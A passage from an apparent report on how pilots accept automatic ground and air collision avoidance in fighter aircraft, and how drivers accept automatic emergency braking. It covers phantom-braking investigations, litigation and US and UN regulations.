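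The first squadron studies were done too early to show how pilots feel about Auto GCAS after a decade of saves. Many of today's F-16 pilots have probably never flown the aircraft without it. They may accept it more easily than their predecessors did, but they have less experience of flying without it.

### Why avoiding other aircraft is harder to accept

Pilots who accept Auto GCAS do not necessarily want Auto ACAS, a similar system for avoiding other aircraft. For the same research, interviewers spoke to 131 F-16 pilots at nine units and 35 F-22 pilots at two units, usually for 20 to 30 minutes. The pilots read a description of Auto ACAS and named what they saw as the biggest barrier to trusting it.

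F-16 pilots were mainly worried about reliability, the data connection between aircraft, and interference with their flying. F-22 pilots were also worried about interference, and about losing an advantage in combat. Both groups need to fly close to other aircraft when they practice dogfighting or inspect a damaged plane. Some pilots feared that an automatic maneuver in close formation would push them into the aircraft beside them.

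These concerns reflect a real difference between the two tasks. Fighter pilots seldom have a reason to fly within a second or two of hitting the ground, but they often have a reason to fly close to another aircraft. A system for avoiding other aircraft therefore has to tell a dangerous approach from an intended one, and the two may look alike until very late.

The other aircraft can also move. Suppose that the system has to decide 1.5 seconds before a possible collision, and the other pilot then starts a 5 g turn. The distance that the other aircraft moves away from its predicted path is

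distance = ½ × acceleration × time² = ½ × 49 m/s² × (1.5 s)² ≈ 55 meters

Without information about what the other pilot is about to do, the system has to allow for an error of this size in any direction, which would constantly interrupt a dogfight. Friendly aircraft can share their plans over a data link, though enemy aircraft will not. Sharing plans can reduce the allowance, but pilots then have to trust the link and the other aircraft's equipment as well as their own.

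The interviewers asked every pilot to name a barrier, so the interviews cannot show how many would refuse Auto ACAS. The pilots also saw benefits, especially in using the system as a last resort when a collision was otherwise certain. When asked the same question about an uncrewed aircraft that would fly as their wingman, pilots also objected to the lack of a human decision maker. With Auto ACAS, they mostly doubted how well it would work, which engineers can improve.

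After the interviews, most of the pilots talked to an expert on Auto ACAS. When the expert showed them a video of the system avoiding a collision at high speed, their trust seemed to rise at once. The observation was informal, and a successful test is selective evidence. The interviewers recommended showing pilots failures too, since a drop in trust is helpful if it makes their expectations more accurate.

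Engineers have worried about whether pilots would accept Auto ACAS since its early tests. In the U.S. Air Force's *Pilots test collision-avoidance system*, Less, a member of the test program, predicted that fighter pilots would accept it because a pilot would know after an activation that the system had "probably just saved his life". This reasoning holds only if needless activations are rare.

### Do pilots fly lower once they trust it?

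Pilots could also trust Auto GCAS too much. If they believe it will always prevent a crash, they may fly closer to the ground and lose some of the safety it provides.

Three of the 15 test pilots said the system would change the way they flew, and one said he had flown lower "more comfortably" with it. The 15 were not a random sample of pilots, and what pilots say about their flying may differ from what they do. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share who would fly differently could be anywhere from about 4 to 48 percent.

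A comment from outside the fighter world suggests that some pilots may fly less carefully when they know their aircraft can recover. *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* covers 13 pilots, one of whom recalled flying aircraft that could not recover from a spin and said that "knowing that I flew more conservatively".

Test pilots were particularly divided over the chevrons that close in on each other before a recovery. The chevrons help the pilot anticipate the maneuver or recover before it starts, but they also show how much closer to the ground the aircraft can go. Pilots who tested the system during development generally wanted the chevrons off by default, while those who tested it for operational use wanted them on. Ho and colleagues later found that the cue could change how F-16 pilots in service flew.

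Even a large change in behavior need not cancel the benefit. Suppose that the system prevents a share *p* of ground collisions, and that pilots who rely on it get into *k* times as many dangerous dives. The number of crashes compared with before is then

crashes with the system ÷ crashes without it = *k* × (1 − *p*)

The benefit disappears when this reaches 1.

| Share of crashes prevented | Increase in dangerous dives that cancels the benefit |
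|---|---|
| 98% | 50 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 75% | 4 times |
| 50% | 2 times |

If the system achieved the 98 percent its designers aimed for, pilots would have to become extremely reckless to be worse off. But *p* is an average over all the ways an aircraft can hit the ground. If pilots take extra risks when the system is on standby or has a faulty component, it prevents none of the resulting crashes. With a less effective system for light aircraft, a smaller increase in risk-taking would also be enough to cancel the benefit.

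The number of official saves gives a rough check on whether pilots take more risks with Auto GCAS. Up to July 2020, the system saved about as many F-16s each year as would have crashed at the old accident rate. If pilots had been getting into twice as many dangerous dives, there should have been about 20 saves by then instead of ten. This is evidence against a dramatic change, but an increase of a quarter could easily go unnoticed. The number also doesn't include cases where pilots fly lower and still recover by themselves.

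A better test would measure altitude directly. Koltai's team proposed a simulator experiment that would show the chevrons to only some pilots and compare each group's altitude with its earlier flights. The Air Force could also use flight recordings to compare how low pilots flew over the same routes before and after they got the system. But flying lower would not always be misuse, because it can protect a fighter from enemy radar.

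### Accepting a system and trusting it to the right degree

A pilot accepts Auto GCAS by leaving it switched on, but also needs to know what it can and cannot do to trust it to the right degree. For example, the system is on standby when the landing gear is down, so a pilot who leaves it on and expects it to prevent a crash during a landing approach has misunderstood it.

Several test pilots said that Auto GCAS would help their colleagues but that they would not need it themselves. Fighter pilots need great confidence to do their job. Their belief that they do not need the system is dangerous only if they switch it off, because even an excellent pilot can faint.

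Too little trust is usually less dangerous than too much, provided that the pilot leaves the system on and does not resist its maneuvers. A skeptical pilot who pulls up early never needs the automatic recovery, while a pilot who counts on it gives up a layer of protection without knowing whether the system will work that day. The test pilots' tendency to trust the system slightly less than its reliability warrants therefore seems sensible.

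When asked to predict how pilots would mark their trust on the graph, one engineer in Niedober's study placed two points, one for trust that the system would save the aircraft and one for trust that it would not interfere with the mission. Pilots can be right about one and wrong about the other. They soon learn from ordinary flying how often the system interferes, but most will never learn from experience whether it would save them.

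### Pilots outside the F-16

The F-16 findings may not apply to all pilots, because all 15 test pilots in the study were white and born in the United States. Some thought that younger pilots, whom they called the "Nintendo" generation, would accept automation more readily, and that pilots from more hierarchical cultures might too. The study did not test these opinions.

Marine Hornet pilots asked for automatic recovery before they had it, which suggests that seeing the system save pilots in another service can create demand. Private pilots may also be more willing than fighter pilots to accept help. Two of the 13 pilots in the disorientation interviews had general aviation experience, and they expected its pilots to be more open to a system that detects disorientation and assists. One pointed out that light aircraft have no ejection seats. But private owners must pay for the equipment themselves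 and may experience more needless activations than F-16 pilots do.

For airliners, Airbus's figures on how often crews leave the autopilot on during RAs don't rely on self-reporting. But leaving the autopilot on requires no action, so a crew that trusts the system looks the same in the figures as one that is too startled to intervene. Interviewing crews after real RAs could distinguish the two.

Civil aviation also has an established way to maintain trust in collision avoidance. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) describes how regulators and research organizations publish booklets on what these systems can do, monitor them in service, and try to fix problems before pilots and controllers lose confidence. This openness about failures as well as successes should also help pilots trust a system to the right degree.

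## Whether drivers accept automatic braking

Research on whether pilots accept automatic recovery draws on a few hundred fighter pilots, most of whom have never had the system activate. Cars offer a much larger test. By model year 2023, manufacturers were fitting AEB to more than 90 percent of new US vehicles, according to a release on Business Wire. Most drivers of these cars have had no training in AEB, and some may not know they have it until it brakes.

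### From sensing to full braking

The car monitors the road ahead with a radar, a camera or both. The radar measures how far away an object is and how quickly the car is approaching it, and the camera helps the software distinguish a car or pedestrian from a road sign. The software divides the distance by the closing speed to get the time to a collision, much as TCAS does. It also has to predict the car's path, because a parked car on the outside of a bend may be straight ahead but not in the way.

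When a crash is imminent, an automatic braking system warns the driver and brakes if the driver does not do enough, according to Automotive Fleet. Many systems brake gently at first, which slows the car a little and gets the driver's attention, and then brake fully. If the driver is braking too weakly, the system adds force.

Drivers can usually stop automatic braking without looking for a button. Under UN Regulation 152, the international standard for automatic emergency braking in cars and vans, the driver can interrupt the braking with a deliberate action that indicates awareness of the danger, such as flooring the accelerator. This makes a false stop easy to cancel, but a panicking driver who presses the wrong pedal may cancel a necessary one.

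### The last moment to brake and the last moment to swerve

As in the earlier example of a car approaching a wall, a car moving at speed *v* and braking with deceleration *a* stops in a distance of *v*²/(2*a*). Without braking, it would cover that distance in *v*/(2*a*) seconds, so the brakes have to come on at least that long before it would reach a stationary obstacle. On a dry road, *a* can be about 9 meters per second squared.

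The driver may also be able to steer around the obstacle. If this means moving the car 2 meters sideways with a sideways acceleration of 5 meters per second squared, it takes √(2 × 2 ÷ 5), or about 0.9 seconds, whatever the car's speed.

A warning has to come earlier than automatic braking by the driver's reaction time. That time is about 0.7 seconds for drivers who expect to brake and about 1.5 seconds for surprised drivers, according to Marc Green's 2000 review of the research. The table uses the longer time.

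| Speed | Last moment to brake | Last moment to swerve | Latest useful warning to brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 0.5 s | 0.9 s | 2.0 s |
| 50 km/h | 0.8 s | 0.9 s | 2.3 s |
| 80 km/h | 1.2 s | 0.9 s | 2.7 s |
| 100 km/h | 1.5 s | 0.9 s | 3.0 s |

At 50 km/h, an automatic brake can wait until the driver can no longer steer around an obstacle, so it cannot interfere with a planned swerve. Auto GCAS works on the same principle, and an alert driver or pilot should almost never notice either system.

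Above about 58 km/h, a system that waits until the driver can no longer swerve will brake too late to stop. At 100 km/h, the car would still hit the obstacle at about 65 km/h, although braking would have removed more than half of its kinetic energy. If the system brakes early enough to stop, it will sometimes brake when the driver was about to change lanes. Much of the argument over AEB rules is about whether systems should brake late or early.

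The warning cannot solve this problem. Regulation 152 requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking, if the system can predict the danger early enough. That gives a driver who is watching the road and ready to brake enough time to react, but not one who looks up from a phone.

### Half the rear-end crashes

The largest study of AEB comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers share data with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator. The carmakers listed each car's features, and the researchers matched these lists with police crash reports. Automotive Dive reports that the data covered 98 million vehicles of 168 models and 21.1 million crashes in 16 states, and that the analysis used about 2.1 million of those crashes.

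Cars with automatic emergency braking had 49 percent fewer rear-end crashes. The reduction rose from 46 percent for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52 percent for 2021 to 2023, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*.

Automatic emergency braking does much less for people outside cars. The version that detects pedestrians reduced single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other non-motorists by only 9 percent. A pedestrian is harder to detect than a car, especially in the dark, and can step into the road less than a second before the car arrives. This matters because pedestrians account for 18 percent of US traffic deaths.

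The PARTS figures come from ordinary driving, which makes them more convincing than test-track results. But nobody assigned the cars to drivers at random, and police reports leave out many minor crashes.

According to MITRE's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, the study also recorded whether a car had AEB, not whether it was on. The 49 percent figure therefore includes the effect of drivers who switched it off. If 7 percent of drivers had switched it off, and they were otherwise typical, AEB would prevent about 53 percent of rear-end crashes when it was on.

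Insurance data show a smaller effect. The Highway Loss Data Institute, a research group funded by insurers, studied Mazdas from model years 2015 to 2023. The institute compared six bundles of features and four stand-alone systems, according to IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026). Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that cars with AEB alone had 13 percent fewer property damage claims.

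The two results are compatible because drivers also make such claims after crashes that AEB is not designed to prevent. If rear-end crashes caused about a quarter of the claims, and AEB halved those crashes without affecting others, claims would fall by about 13 percent.

Automatic emergency braking has traditionally worked best at low speeds, where crashes are least likely to kill. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) introduced a tougher test at higher speeds, and only three of the first ten small SUVs did well. IIHS's *Automakers make big strides in front crash prevention* (2025) reports that by February 2025, 22 of the latest 30 vehicles earned a good or acceptable rating, which suggests that carmakers can improve quickly when a published rating depends on it.

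### Why cars brake for nothing

In some phantom braking, which would be called a nuisance activation in aviation, the system detects a real object but misjudges what will happen next. For example, when the car ahead slows to turn into a driveway, the driver behind keeps going because that car will be out of the way in a second. The software has only the distance and the closing speed, so it brakes. A parked car on the outside of a bend can cause the same mistake.

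Other false stops resemble erroneous activations because there is no obstacle. A steel plate in the road or a bridge overhead can return a strong radar echo, and a camera system can misidentify a shadow as a solid object. Using both sensors helps when one can correct the other, but the software still needs a rule for when their readings conflict. If it brakes only when both detect an obstacle, it will miss more real ones.

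Tesla owners complained mostly about unexpected braking on fast roads, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. Some of Tesla's complaint and field data coincided with its mid-2021 switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone, according to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026). This suggests that removing the radar contributed to the problem, though it does not explain false stops in cars that have radar.

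Honda's *2018–20 Accord/2017–19 CR-V CMBS Software Update* (2026), a dealer bulletin published on July 24, 2026, attributes possible unexpected deceleration to "software programming issues" and tells technicians to install new software. A week later, Honda (2026) replaced it with a version that leaves out this explanation and describes the update as a way to "enhance driver experience". The revised version also covers adaptive cruise control and a system that helps keep the car on the road. The update changes when or how much these systems slow the car.

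Even a good system will probably produce more false stops than useful ones, for the same reason that ground avoidance does in light aircraft. Suppose a driver would cause one rear-end crash in 100 years of driving, and AEB prevents half of such crashes, or one every 200 years. If it also brakes falsely once every ten years, there are 20 false stops for each crash it prevents. Most drivers with this system would experience several false stops and never have a crash prevented.

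### The Tesla and Honda investigations

NHTSA has investigated phantom braking in cars from both companies. The table gives the number of complaints that drivers made to the regulator.

| Vehicles | Number of vehicles | Complaints to NHTSA | Complaints alleging a crash | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla Model 3 and Y, 2021–22 | 695,000 | 1,182 | 0 | Closed June 2026 |
| Honda CR-V, 2017–22, and Accord, 2018–22 | about 3 million | 1,294 | 31 | Still open in spring 2026 |
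| Honda Insight, 2019–22, and Passport, 2019–23 | 295,125 | 106 | 3 | Upgraded January 2025 |

These complaints don't show how often phantom braking happens, because most drivers who experience a false stop probably never tell the government, and some who do have had several false stops. Tesla had one complaint to NHTSA for every 590 cars, and the larger Honda investigation had one for every 2,300. After the agency added reports that owners had made to Tesla and removed duplicates, the Tesla total rose to 25,900, or one for every 27 cars.

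Publicity also affects the number of complaints. Complaints about the Teslas rose from 99 at the end of 2021 to 314 by February 16, 2022, when the investigation opened. NHTSA notes that complaints coincided with media coverage and a recall. They later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. Tesla's early 2022 software updates to address the problem probably helped, but owners may also have become used to the braking or stopped reporting it.

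The Tesla investigation covered braking by adaptive cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, which drivers choose to engage, rather than by AEB, which monitors the road all the time. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 miles per hour over one to three seconds. The midpoints of those ranges give a deceleration of about 3.4 meters per second squared, a little over a third of full braking. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lanes.

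NHTSA closed the case because it had found no crashes and considered the hazard low. It added that closing the case did not rule out a defect.

The larger Honda case does involve AEB, and it looks more serious. CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported* reports that NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in April 2024. Reports from all sources described 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries that may be related. Honda suggested that some customers may have misunderstood the system's limits. According to NHTSA, many owners said that dealers could not reproduce the problem or called it normal.

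For the Insight and Passport, NHTSA counted eight injuries in addition to the three alleged crashes.

Investigators may find that some of the alleged crashes had other causes. Still, the Hondas drew far fewer complaints per car than the Teslas but dozens of crash allegations, so the number of complaints is a poor guide to how dangerous false braking is. How hard the car brakes and how close the next car is matter more.

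### In court

Honda owners also sued, in a class action that began in 2018 and reached trial in March 2026. By then it covered only 2017–19 CR-Vs and 2018–20 Accords in certain states. *Honda System Not 'Perfect,' But Also Not Defective, Jury Told* (Varona, 2026) reports that the case involved claims by more than 100,000 drivers. That figure includes everyone in the class, not only drivers whose cars had braked falsely.

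Honda argued that no automatic emergency braking system can be perfect, that its manuals list the limitations, and that an imperfect system can still prevent crashes. This is a reasonable point about these systems in general, but a system that prevents many crashes can still have a fault its maker could have fixed.

On March 31, the jury found that the owners had not proved breach of contract under California or New York law. It could not agree on a claim under a California consumer protection law, according to Daily Journal's *Jury delivers partial verdict for Honda in braking defect class action* (2026). Less than four months later, Honda issued its software update for the same models and years.

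A Model 3 owner filed a similar suit against Tesla in 2023. The owner alleges that the car's collision monitoring system activates when there is no danger, and that these false activations also led Tesla to overcharge for insurance. In November 2024, a federal judge narrowed the case but let the phantom braking claim proceed, Carscoops reports.

### How many drivers leave it on

The best evidence of acceptance is whether drivers leave the system on. About a decade ago, IIHS researchers checked nearly a thousand cars that owners had brought to dealerships for service. Front crash prevention, which includes automatic emergency braking, was on in 93 percent of the cars that had it, compared with only 51 percent for systems that warn drivers about leaving their lane or steer them back.

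As with the airline crews who left the autopilot on, this method does not rely on self-reporting, but it cannot distinguish approval from inaction. The 93 percent figure therefore shows that few people dislike AEB enough to turn it off, but it does not show how many value it.

Drivers probably accept AEB more readily than lane warnings because it intervenes less often. A lane warning may sound several times on one trip, often when the driver has crossed the line on purpose without signaling, while AEB can go years without activating. A later IIHS check found lane systems switched on in nearly nine out of ten cars, so drivers' dislike of them was not permanent. By then, carmakers had made many of the systems less irritating.

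Drivers who have experienced phantom braking can react much more strongly. CarComplaints.com's *Honda Wins Phantom Braking Lawsuit Trial* reports that some owners in the Honda case said they had stopped driving their cars, although they could turn the system off with a button. One owner of a 2019 CR-V told NHTSA that it had braked hard at about 40 miles per hour at a green light with a clear road. "I felt I was close to being rear ended," the driver said in the complaint, quoted in GearCrushers' *Honda Sued Over Phantom Braking in CR-V and Accord*.

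An owner who stops driving the car instead of pressing the button that turns off automatic braking may not know about the button, or may not trust it to work. Either way, the distrust has spread from one function to the whole vehicle. F-16 pilots, by contrast, blamed a needless automatic recovery on one aircraft's hardware and kept trusting the software. They could ask engineers and had heard about colleagues the system had saved, reassurance that a driver lacks when the dealer cannot reproduce the problem.

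Complaints and lawsuits overrepresent the angriest drivers, and people may exaggerate when money is at stake. Honda pointed out in court that one plaintiff had sold his Accord to a used car dealer without mentioning the supposed defect. The evidence does not show how an ordinary false stop changes drivers' trust. A study could compare how many drivers switch AEB off in the months before and after a false stop, since many cars could record both the stop and the switch-off.

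### The American rule

NHTSA issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127) in May 2024. It makes AEB compulsory on new cars and light trucks. Harris, Cheatum and Brown (2026), in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, list its main performance requirements:

- Avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 miles per hour (100 km/h).
- Brake automatically for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 miles per hour, and with a pedestrian at up to 45.
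- Detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness.

NHTSA estimated that its automatic emergency braking rule would prevent at least 360 deaths and over 24,000 injuries a year. The carmakers' trade association said the rule would "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" and asked the agency to reconsider. The agency mostly refused. The Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) describes the few changes it made, such as clearer requirements for the warnings and a correction to one pedestrian test. The association sued in January 2025, and the court paused the case the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule.

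The association's prediction about frustrated drivers has some basis in physics. To stop from 80 km/h, a car has to start braking about a third of a second before the last moment when its driver could still swerve, and this gap grows with speed. More false stops are therefore likely unless the sensors and software get better at predicting what drivers and other traffic will do. But the association also has a financial interest in a weaker rule, and nobody has yet measured how often cars that meet this rule brake unnecessarily.

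FMVSS 127 includes two tests for false activation, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The system may not add more than 0.25 g of braking, or about 2.5 meters per second squared, in either test. A typical stop from the Tesla complaints would exceed that limit, although some of the gentler ones would not.

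These tests cover two known causes of phantom braking, but they cannot measure how often it happens. A car that brakes falsely once every 10,000 miles would almost certainly pass both. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate was lower than that, testers would have to drive about 30,000 miles in ordinary traffic without a false stop. That is far less than a light aircraft would have to fly to prove the equivalent, and a carmaker could cover it in a few weeks with a handful of cars.

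On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the automatic emergency braking deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 for large manufacturers, and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the proposal to preliminary tests in which cars from model year 2025 could not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in low light. The agency also asked for data on false braking and on the dangers of unexpected stops. The 2029 deadline still applies until NHTSA makes the change final.

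Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the proposal an "unnecessary delay", as Perez (2026) reports in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*. If each model year of cars that met the standard would save 360 lives over time, a two-year delay would lead to about 720 more deaths, minus those that carmakers prevent by improving their systems anyway. But a rushed system that brakes needlessly could injure people and make drivers distrust AEB. NHTSA has published an estimate only of the standard's benefit, so the benefit cannot yet be compared with the harm from false braking.

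### The UN rule and the off switch

The European Union has required automatic emergency braking on all new cars since July 2024, under standards based on UN Regulation 152. The regulation requires less braking than the American rule. Cars have to avoid a stationary vehicle at speeds up to about 40 km/h. From there up to 60 km/h, they only have to reduce the impact speed. At 40 km/h, a car can stop if it starts braking 0.6 seconds before impact, when it is too late to swerve. A carmaker can therefore meet the avoidance requirement without interrupting a driver who still has time to steer clear.

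Regulation 152 requires the system to avoid braking when the driver would not recognize an impending collision. This is similar to how Auto GCAS defines a nuisance, but the regulation sets no limit on how often false braking may occur.

The two rules also differ on whether drivers may turn AEB off. Regulation 152 allows an off switch if using it takes at least two deliberate actions and AEB comes back on each time the car starts. The American rule bans controls whose only purpose is to switch off AEB, with exceptions such as those for police vehicles. A setting with another main purpose, such as a towing mode, may still turn AEB off.

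If automatic braking turns back on at the start of every trip, drivers cannot forget to re-enable it. Drivers who dislike it also have to turn it off each time, which most people will not bother to do unless the system is really troublesome.

Banning AEB off switches completely would add little protection if drivers accept AEB as widely as they did in the IIHS check. Getting the last 7 percent to use it would raise the reduction in rear-end crashes from 49 percent to about 53. A ban would matter more if the stricter braking requirements caused more false stops and many drivers began to switch AEB off. But it would also leave a driver with a faulty car no way to stop the false braking except to have the car repaired or stop driving it. Honda replied to its owners that they could have pressed a button, but a company whose cars had no button could not give that reply.

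### What a car can do that an aircraft cannot

An automatic brake has an easier task than an automatic pull-up, because a stopped car is usually safe. An aircraft has to keep flying, so the software must also check the escape path for obstacles, since a light aircraft that turns away from one ridge may turn toward another.

The main danger of stopping is being hit from behind. Suppose two cars are traveling at 100 km/h, one second apart, when the front one brakes by mistake at 9 meters per second squared. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and then brakes just as hard. By then the front car is 13.5 meters per second slower, and the second car hits it at that relative speed, about 49 km/h. The second driver would have needed a gap of at least 42 meters, instead of 28, to avoid the crash.

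The milder braking in the Tesla complaints is far less dangerous. If a car loses 15 miles per hour over two seconds, a car behind it that does not slow gets less than 7 meters closer in that time. This may explain why there are tens of thousands of reports and no known crashes.

False stops are less dangerous when the following car also has AEB. If that car starts braking within half a second, it needs a gap of only 14 meters in the same example. Drivers who stop abruptly at red light cameras create a similar danger for those behind, and IIHS's *Autobrake slashes rear-end crash risk associated with red light safety cameras* (2025) reports that AEB prevents many of the resulting rear-end crashes. As more cars get AEB, a false stop by one of them therefore becomes less likely to cause a crash. Aircraft get no such help with ground avoidance, because the ground cannot move.

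The relationship between performance and nuisance interventions also holds for cars. At high speed, a car has to brake while its driver could still swerve, just as a light aircraft that climbs poorly has to turn while its pilot might still have a plan. In both cases, engineers can reduce needless interventions by adding another escape maneuver or making the existing one stronger. Better sensors also help, but they cannot detect what the driver or pilot intends to do.

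Drivers' willingness to leave AEB on is also encouraging for private aviation, because it suggests that people without special training will keep an automatic system that is on by default and seldom acts. It is weaker evidence that pilots would keep a system that intervenes on many landing circuits, as the Tulsa team's simulations predicted would happen with student pilots. The lane warning, which about half of drivers switched off until carmakers improved it, is a more relevant comparison for such a system.
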